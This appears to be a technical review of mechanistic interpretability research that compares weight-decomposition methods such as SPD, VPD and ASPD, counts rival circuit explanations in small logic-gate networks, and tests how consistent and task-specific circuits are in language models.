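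The lookup table fails once the other components must be removable in any combination. For the input (1, 0), keeping the piece for 120 degrees as well gives (1.25, −0.43), and keeping all three pieces while removing only the leftover gives (1.5, 0). Under the same requirement, two components don't count as unimportant just because they cancel, since removing only one of them would change the output.

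Simplicity, finally, rules out declaring the whole network to be one component.

### Components as large as the network

Braun and colleagues derive their requirements from the minimum description length principle. They want the shortest description of the components that the network uses on each input. A matrix of rank r with m rows and n columns takes about r(m + n) numbers to write down, instead of mn, so the description's length grows with the ranks of the active components. Rank changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for training. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), instead penalises the sum of a matrix's singular values, each raised to a power between 0 and 1. Singular values measure the matrix's strength along separate directions, and the penalty favours concentrating the same total strength in fewer directions. With a power of ½, for example, singular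 values of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2, while 1.41 and 0 give 1.19.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component affects the output. It keeps the k components with the largest estimates and trains them to reproduce the output without the others.

The team tested APD on three small networks whose parts it thought it knew. The first compresses several features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, and a column matters only when its feature is present. The second network approximates 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with 50 neurons, and the third spreads that task over two layers. APD recovered the expected parts in all three, apart from small errors.

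The method has two serious drawbacks. Someone has to choose k, the number of active components, before knowing what the components are. Each component also has as many parameters as the network, so 10,000 components of a model with 28 million weights would have 280 billion parameters in total.

### Rank-one pieces and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and leaves it for later to group pieces that belong together. Instead of fixing k, it trains small networks to predict each piece's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, on each input. The method then multiplies the piece by

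m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, and a piece with importance 0 may end up anywhere between absent and full strength. Training penalises any change in the network's output under these random masks, and also penalises high importance. A piece should therefore get a high value only if weakening it would do damage.

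SPD recovered the columns of the weight matrix almost exactly on the network that squeezes five features into two dimensions. Its columns were within about 1% of the true length, whereas APD's were about 10% too short. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix in the middle of the network. SPD used only two of its 20 available pieces for that matrix, while APD failed to find the right parts.

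The two methods gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions. APD split its output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 pieces that were active together, in effect a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq's team thinks APD went wrong because of a badly chosen k. However, SPD also split the matrix into about 100 pieces when the penalty on importance was too heavy. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that this splitting largely disappears if the masks can't fall below zero. The earlier code had allowed negative masks.

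Even in the preferred answer, only the sum of the 50 pieces is identifiable. The pieces are always active together, so any M that mixes them gives an equally good set. The pieces SPD returned did not align with any particular axes.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers by letting a piece's importance depend on the surrounding tokens. Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf, and found 96 active pieces. Suppressing the pieces specific to one athlete made the model much less likely to name his sport and had little effect on the other sentence. But two sentences constrain the decomposition very little, and Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers only a small part of a model, training can write new computations into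 the unused pieces. They reduced this risk by testing the pieces in random subsets of layers while keeping the original weights in the other layers.

### Masks chosen to do damage

The 2026 paper by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover | Squared difference between the weights and the sum of the pieces | 10,000,000 |
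| Random masks | Change in output when unimportant pieces get random strengths | 0.5 |
| Adversarial masks | Change in output under the most harmful strengths an optimiser finds | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of gᵖ over all pieces | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Importance of pieces that many inputs need | 0.0001 |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so that the importance loss comes to resemble a count of important pieces.

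The leftover is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. VPD treats it as an extra component with importance zero, so the masks can remove it too.

Random masks test the average case, and the average can look fine even if some masks ruin the output. The adversarial loss uses gradient ascent to search for those masks. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without it, they found masks that made the model perform worse than random, even though the masks only affected pieces with low importance.

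An unrestricted search would be too strict. Unused circuits add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, but a mask that removed only the negative contributions would make the rest add up. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore apply the same strengths to every text in a batch, so that the strengths can't be fitted to the noise in one text. In training, they carry the strengths over from one batch to the next, which takes less compute.

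The frequency loss discourages a single piece from doing two jobs. If two circuits share a write direction and are never active together, one rank-one piece can hold both. Suppose this shared piece is important on half of all tokens, while separate pieces would each be important on a quarter. The importance loss is the same in both cases. The frequency loss multiplies each piece's share of tokens by roughly the base-2 logarithm of its token count. For a batch of 32,768 tokens, that gives 0.5 × 14 = 7.0 for the shared piece and 2 × 0.25 × 13 = 6.5 for the separate ones, so it favors separate pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by description length, since errors in a frequently used piece do damage more often and its numbers must therefore be more precise. They accept that rank and frequency are only proxies for simplicity, and that nobody has a principled measure of how simple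 a piece's computation is.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They gave its 24 weight matrices a total of 38,912 rank-one pieces. After training, 9,972 were still in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each token position.

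The next table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces. The last column gives the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, no leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
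| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the 205 or so important pieces raises the loss by 0.23, so the typical probability the network gives the right token falls by about a fifth. The loss is lower when the unimportant pieces stay on at random strengths than when they are turned off, which suggests that together they still contribute something.

The adversarial results are worse. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the output diverged from the original model's by 0.83. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Uniform guessing among the model's 50,277 tokens would diverge by at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are therefore essential, and an importance of zero means only that a piece can be removed in most combinations.

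Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better searches during training would make the pieces more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals a researcher would realistically perform. The answer matters because robustness would let researchers combine explanations. If the unimportant pieces could be removed in any combination, researchers could pool the pieces needed for one input with those needed for another, and the pool would still work for both.

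The number of pieces needed to explain a prediction depends on the kind of ablation, as it does for circuits in general. For example, the model correctly closes an angle bracket after "< u , v", and 14 pieces are enough to reproduce this when all the others are turned off. The same 14 fail completely under adversarial masks. For a similar prediction, one token before the comma, a set chosen to withstand such masks had 162 pieces.

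Many pieces are easy to interpret. In one attention layer, a piece of the query matrix responds to forms of "to be", and a piece of the key matrix responds to "it". Another pair of query and key pieces, both important on more than 96% of tokens, makes several of the layer's six heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing most of the other query pieces had little effect. A researcher studying heads individually would probably have attributed the behaviour to one head.

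Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece that is active after the first character of an emoticon, changing its write direction so that the model would predict the "o" of a surprised face. This worked, but a small set of extra weights trained on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. When trained on only 10 examples, the extra weights had fewer side effects near the emoticon but more in other text. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task that seemed to have a few pieces used only for it.

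### Compact for one token, not for the model

We can calculate how compact this explanation is from the published matrix sizes. Each piece of an attention matrix has 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, and each piece of a matrix in the neuron layers has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 9,972 pieces in use therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many are of each type. The original matrices contain 28 million, so the explanation is somewhere between about half their size and a third larger.

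The saving varies between layers. The paper gives a full breakdown for one layer, where 386 attention pieces and 462 others hold about 2.4 million numbers, a third as many as the layer's 7.1 million weights. The first layer uses 3,709 pieces. At most 3,072 of these can be attention pieces, which are smaller than the others, so all 3,709 together hold at least 7.2 million numbers, which is no saving.

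On a single token, the 205 important pieces hold only 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or about 1% to 3% of the weights. Like an SAE, VPD is compact because few parts of a large collection are active at once.

A separate transformer produces the list by predicting the importance of every piece at every position. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, some 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to explain. Storing the list instead would take about 2,700 bits per token (205 labels of 13.3 bits each), but a stored list covers only text already run through the model. Explaining why a piece matters on some inputs and not on others would require replacing the large transformer with a simple rule for each piece, such as "matters after an opening bracket". The team's automatically generated descriptions of the pieces are a start, but they do not compute anything.

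### The same number of pieces, but different ones

Feature splitting makes the size of an SAE's dictionary partly arbitrary, so Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether VPD has the same problem. They trained it with half, one, two and four times the original number of pieces, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This is lower than 9,972 because they used a different threshold here, counting a piece only if it was active at least once per million tokens.) Sparsity and reconstruction also barely changed. For transcoders on the same model, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

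This is strong evidence that, given enough pieces, VPD converges on a number of them for this model. A second check, which counted how many pieces of a small decomposition had more than one match in a large one, is less convincing. Two pieces matched if the cosine similarity between their write directions was above 0.5. The share with more than one match was 57% for one pair of transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's pieces also match poorly between decompositions of the same size, so its low share may partly reflect pieces that have no match at all.

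To measure agreement between seeds, the researchers trained VPD five times and recorded each piece's highest cosine similarity with any piece in another run. They did the same for transcoders:

| Method | Average highest cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD, groups of pieces | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
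| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |

The cosine similarity of two whole pieces is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, so it is lower than either. It was 0.01 before training, so training does make the pieces from different runs more alike. Still, VPD's results are much less consistent across runs than those of ordinary transcoders, and the pieces can differ between runs even when their number is stable.

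Mixing between pieces that are always active together could explain part of the disagreement. In that case, different runs should agree better on groups of pieces than on single ones. Bushnaq and colleagues form groups by minimising

Σ s_i (log₂ K + α r_i)

where K is the number of groups, s_i is how often group i is important, and r_i is the number of pieces in it. Merging two pieces saves a label whenever both are important, but it adds an unneeded piece to the description whenever only one is. The weight α sets the exchange rate. With 10,000 groups and two equally common pieces, merging pays at α = 1 if one is important on more than 13% of the tokens where the other is. At α = 10, the figure is 60%. The grouping therefore depends on a number that the researcher chooses.

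Grouping only raised the agreement between runs from 0.28 to 0.32, so mixing within groups is unlikely to be the main cause of the low agreement, unless the groups are poor. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they did not tune α carefully, and their method also misses pieces that work together at different token positions.

They are unsure how much the disagreement matters. They suspect that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all equally faithful to the model, and they value faithfulness more than agreement between seeds. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that training often stops short of the best decomposition. SPD reliably found the known parts of the small five-feature network from different seeds. It would be useful to test a larger network with known parts next, because researchers could then tell whether the runs differ from the truth or only from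 one another.

### Transcoders trained on the same objective

At first, VPD seemed better than transcoders at predicting text with few active parts. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four layers of neurons at once and measured how much the loss rose. The loss rose less with VPD at a given sparsity, whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or active parameters.

VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders it outperformed were trained on each layer's activations. Training transcoders on the output as well eliminated VPD's lead. With 16 active latents, the best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

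The transcoders' results held only under the conditions they were trained in. Those with the low score had been trained on the original model's activations. When they received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with such errors failed when given the original activations. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under every condition. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves the score without describing the original layers. This is a better argument for VPD than the original comparison, because an explanation of a layer should not depend on what has replaced the other layers.

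### Letting activations choose the pieces

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone can't determine the right decomposition, because a matrix can be decomposed in many ways and you can't tell from the matrix which ones the model uses. They propose using activations as the missing constraint. They also criticise VPD for learning about every matrix partly from the model's final output, because in a deep model that signal has to travel back through all the later layers.

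Their method, ASPD, trains one sparse encoder for two purposes. Each latent represents a feature of the activations, as in an SAE, and also switches one rank-one piece on or off. The output of a weight matrix is then approximately

ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c·x) u_c

where g_c is 1 if latent c is active and 0 otherwise. Training requires the latents to reconstruct the activations and the active pieces to reconstruct the matrix's output. Ideally, Cao and colleagues would have measured how removing each feature affects each piece and the reverse, but that would be far too expensive. Sharing the latents is their substitute.

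The comparison of ASPD with VPD used one matrix from each of three models: GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model tried to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same piece. On Gemma, it succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% of the time for VPD, the same as chance. The sets of tokens that activated VPD's pieces also overlapped much more. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output improved VPD, as expected from the criticism, but it still did worse than ASPD.

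VPD's chance-level score may partly reflect poor tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD usually needs its learning rates and loss weights adjusted for each new model, and on their own model VPD scored close to transcoders trained layer by layer in a similar test. The comparison is good evidence that ASPD is easier to apply to large models, but weaker evidence that VPD can't work on them.

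ASPD achieves this ease by dropping two of VPD's requirements. Its pieces need not add up to the original weights, and the inactive ones need not be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding losses for these requirements but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. Their decomposition of the GPT-2 matrix has 24,576 pieces of 3,840 numbers each, which by my calculation from the published sizes is 40 times as many numbers as the matrix itself. About 32 pieces are active per token, and together they contain about 5% as many numbers as the matrix.

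Without those demands, the lookup table for the copying layer becomes acceptable again. Three latents could each detect one of the three inputs and switch on the piece for that input, and both reconstructions would be perfect. But unlike the real layer, the table would not copy every input. If an input at 90 degrees switched on only the piece for 120 degrees, the output would be (−0.43, 0.75) instead of (0, 1).

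## Enumerating every circuit in a small network

Comparing a few decompositions of the same model can reveal rival explanations, but not how many remain undiscovered. In a network with only a handful of neurons, researchers can test every candidate explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks trained on logic gates and counted the explanations that pass the usual interpretability tests.

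The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections in total, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets of connections to check.

### Two ways to search

In one strategy, "where-then-what", the team finds a circuit and then interprets it. A circuit is perfect if it gives the same answers as the full network on every test input when everything else is removed. To interpret a circuit, the researchers choose a threshold for each neuron and count activations above it as 1 and below it as 0. They then look for a logic gate that computes each neuron's value from the values of the neurons feeding into it.

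The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm, such as "at least one input is on, and not both", and searches for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test whether a neuron holds "at least one input is on", the researchers use an interchange intervention. They record the neuron's activation on the input (0, 1), then run the network on (0, 0) and overwrite the neuron's activation with the recorded value. The same swap in the algorithm makes "at least one" true and leaves "not both" true, so the network should output 1 even though both inputs are 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. A mapping from the algorithm to the neurons is perfect if this accuracy is 100% for every intermediate value.

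### How many explanations pass

The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total. For the other strategy, the team tried only two candidate algorithms and found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total when nested versions of the same mapping are counted once.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The true number of circuit readings is higher, because the team could feasibly test only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network.

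The number of explanations fell as networks learned more gates at once, up to about four gates, and didn't change significantly beyond that. Spare neurons probably account for some of the alternatives, since a network that computes more gates has fewer to spare. Untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. They say the full network has at least as many if its earlier layers contain a valid circuit. This is always true, because their definition allows a circuit to include all of the earlier layers. But the 3,209 circuits formed this way share about 117,000 connections and differ only in the last 21.

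### Which explanations are really rivals

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of these differences look harmless. For another XOR network, they list all 24 interpretations of one small circuit, so we can check how the interpretations differ.

Call the circuit's neurons P and Q in the first hidden layer and R and S in the second. The published thresholds imply that each neuron has three levels, which depend on how many inputs are on:

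| Inputs on | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | high | high | middle | middle |
| One | middle | middle | low | high |
| Both | low | low | high | low |

A logic gate has only two values, so every reading must divide three levels into two groups. P means "not both" if the middle level counts as 1 and "neither" if it counts as 0. P and Q must have different meanings, because otherwise the later neurons couldn't distinguish all three cases. In half of the readings P means "not both" and Q means "neither", and in the other half it is the reverse. Three combinations of thresholds work for R and S, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to divide the levels.

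The list has 24 readings because each of these six appears under four different sets of gate names. For example, if P means "not both" and Q means "neither", Q can never be 1 while P is 0. The gates "P or Q" and "P" differ only in that case, but the list counts them as two readings of S.

The 24 readings therefore reduce to six, and all six are compatible with a single description in which every neuron encodes how many inputs are on. In this circuit, the readings appear to conflict because they treat three-level neurons as two-valued gates. An experimenter could distinguish "P or Q" from "P" by setting P to the value it has when two inputs are on and Q to the value it has when none are. The test for a valid reading covers only combinations of values that real inputs produce, so it excludes this experiment.

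For the same network, four of the 56 XOR formulas the team considered had perfect mappings, with 12 such mappings in total. Two are "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which are logically equivalent and use the same neurons. The other two compute XOR and then check again that at least one input is on, which never changes the answer on a real input.

The extra check does matter under an intervention, though. Suppose both inputs are off, and a neuron that the published mappings assign to "at least one is on" is set to the value it has when one input is on. The output should become 1 under the short formula, but stay 0 under the formula with the extra check, because other neurons still encode XOR as 0. The network has only one output, so these two mappings can't both be perfect under the published definition, yet both are on the list. Either the search used a weaker test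 than the definition or the list contains an error. The number of mappings may be too high, but this wouldn't affect the number of circuits.

### Why the smallest circuit is not enough

Duplicate neurons can also produce many circuits. Suppose r neurons each turn on when at least one input is on, and the next layer needs a signal from only one of them. Any non-empty group of these neurons works, so there are 2ʳ − 1 possible circuits, or 31 for five copies. They all describe the same algorithm and differ only in which copies they include.

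Choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between the r circuits with one copy each, and it omits copies that the intact network uses. Even a very small circuit can have several readings. The circuit with 24 readings was among the 12 sparsest of that network's 59 circuits. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than an entirely different one. They report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

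However, the smallest set is sometimes unique. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ from one another only in random seed. The task was indirect object identification, in which a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The team tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads by inserting activations from another prompt and checking whether the answer changed accordingly.

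GPT-2 small needed three heads. Each of the other five models needed two, and only one of the 10,296 possible pairs among its 144 heads was enough. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so the difference did not show in their behaviour. The size of the smallest set also depends on how often the swap must succeed. At a stricter threshold of 95%, some of the five models needed three heads instead of two. At that threshold, one model went from needing two heads to three and back to two during the second half of its training, with no corresponding change in accuracy.

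### Prediction and control, or a full account

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. This works well for duplicate neurons, since a circuit with either copy predicts the same outputs. But someone who knows about only one copy would wrongly expect its removal to stop the computation. Whether an explanation is good enough therefore depends on which predictions people need from it. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by measurable results, still needs causal inference to determine when a success should carry over to new conditions.

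Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation should cover all of the network's states and justify causally why it excludes any part. This could reduce the number of valid circuits. Suppose neurons *a* and *b* are both 1 when at least one input is on and 0 otherwise, and the next neuron turns on when *a* + *b* is above 0.5. If removing a neuron means setting it to zero, then *a* alone, *b* alone, and both together are all valid circuits. If a circuit must instead work whatever values the excluded neurons take, *a* alone fails, because setting *b* to 1 when both inputs are off turns the next neuron on by mistake. The circuit with *b* alone fails for the same reason, so only the circuit with both is valid.

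Adversarial parameter decomposition places a similar requirement on its unimportant weight pieces, and its results suggest that the requirement is hard to meet in a language model. The explanation also gets longer, because it has to include every copy. A unique explanation may not always be possible either. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

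### Maps that can fit any network

In the XOR experiments, each intermediate value belonged to particular neurons. In larger networks, researchers usually rotate the activations first, so that a value can lie along any direction. The definition of causal alignment also allows nonlinear maps. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any invertible map, they can align almost any algorithm perfectly with almost any network.

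Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The construction relies on each input x having its own activations, which allows the map to identify x from them. The map can then compute the algorithm's intermediate value v(x) and store it in one coordinate, with the identity of x in the others. An interchange intervention replaces v(x) with v(x′), the value from another input. If the two values differ, no real input corresponds to the new combination, so the map can translate it back into any activations, and is defined to use ones that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The interventions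 then succeed because the map carries out the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, with an algorithm whose only intermediate value is the order of the names. A nonlinear map reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. For Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's own fairly closely and was almost perfect only once the model was fully trained.

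This is some reason to trust linear maps more, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that preference formally. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task too. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports a clearer failure, in which a more flexible kind of linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

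We can check the nonlinear map by testing it on new inputs. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the map's accuracy was low, so its earlier success probably depended on memorised names. We can also count the map as part of the explanation. Reading one value along a direction takes one number per activation, while an eight-layer map needs many more and may contain most of the computation. An explanation that depends on such a map isn't compact, even if the algorithm is short.

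Restricting the maps has a drawback if networks store values nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends the method, cites small recurrent networks that do this, but reports that nobody had found a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained language model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented, unless the alignment also assigns each variable its own part of the network.

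### Alternative groups of neurons in language models

A language model has too many possible circuits to enumerate, but a small group of its neurons has few enough subsets to test them all. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions that require an intermediate step. For example, the answer to one question about *The Lion King* is Scar, but the model must identify Simba first. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question that asks only for the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

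Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two such subsets existed for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

The neurons' effects roughly add up, so these alternatives need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose the 12 neurons together can reduce the right answer's lead by 10 logits. If the lead is 4 logits, two separate groups that each reduce it by 5 can both change the answer. If the lead is 6, two separate groups would need to total more than 12 logits, so at most one can change the answer. Alternatives should therefore be more common when the model is less confident. Yavuz found them for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4 logits and for 4 of the 13 others,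 but chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results.

In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The lead depended partly on these neurons being active, but the experiment showed no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Comparing the group with random neurons would not have revealed this.

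### Different circuits, same computation?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their copying task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, 75 in all. The extraction method tests connections one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the output.

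The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", and conclude that the extraction method picks from many subsets of connections that do the same job. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests found different circuits. The tests could miss an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and didn't cover differences between token positions or between features within a component.

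The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains any of them. If a head has 50 outgoing connections and the circuit includes one, the test also includes the other 49. Scoring circuits this way raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

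*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that researchers make when analysing a circuit, and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. This result and the one from Bayat Makou's team can both be right, because that team changed the inputs and kept the method the same, and circuits that agree across inputs may still differ when the analysis changes.

### Consistent or specific, but not both

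A circuit that explains how a model does a task should stay similar from one example to the next and matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties on five language models and six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units that appeared most important. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

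They did this for components, meaning attention heads and whole layers of neurons, and again for individual neurons. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's is. The two columns of results are for two ways of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP:

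| Measure | Units | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Components | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Reuse | Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | Components | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Specificity gap (points) | Neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, while neuron circuits are specific but change from example to example. In Gemma 2 2B, the low specificity of component circuits comes from the layers of neurons, which make up 26 of the model's 234 components. A circuit with 10% of the components has about 23, and over 90% of the units in the circuits found with EAP-IG were layers of neurons. The circuit for a task was therefore close to a list of all the model's layers of neurons, which every task needs.

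Few neurons are reused across examples, but the selection isn't random. If the neurons were chosen at random for each example, practically none would appear in half of 1,000 examples. Removing the few that do recur badly hurts performance on most tasks. Indirect object identification is an exception, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so they did not combine the two advantages.

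Changing the method also altered the circuits more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number in at least one of them. For components, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.
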